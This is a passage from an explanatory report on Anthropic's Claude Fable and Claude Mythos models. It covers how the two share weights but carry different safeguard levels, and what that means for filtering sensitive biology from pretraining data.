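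Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the clearest examples of this approach. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through programmes for trusted organisations, including some in the life sciences. Version 5.2 of both followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic said it could offer Fable 5.2 to everyone because of its strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that these safeguards are as robust as those in version 5.1 and cause fewer unnecessary blocks.

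Mythos and Fable have the same weights, so they had the same pretraining. Anthropic therefore cannot be using filtered data to give the public a different model from the one approved biologists get, as O'Brien had proposed. If it had removed most sensitive biology from the shared model's training data, Mythos would be much less useful to the researchers it is meant for, and Fable's biology safeguards would be less necessary.

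A narrow filter would cause neither problem. Removing explicit weapons instructions would hardly affect a vaccine laboratory's work, and the model would keep all the general virology knowledge that Fable's safeguards control.
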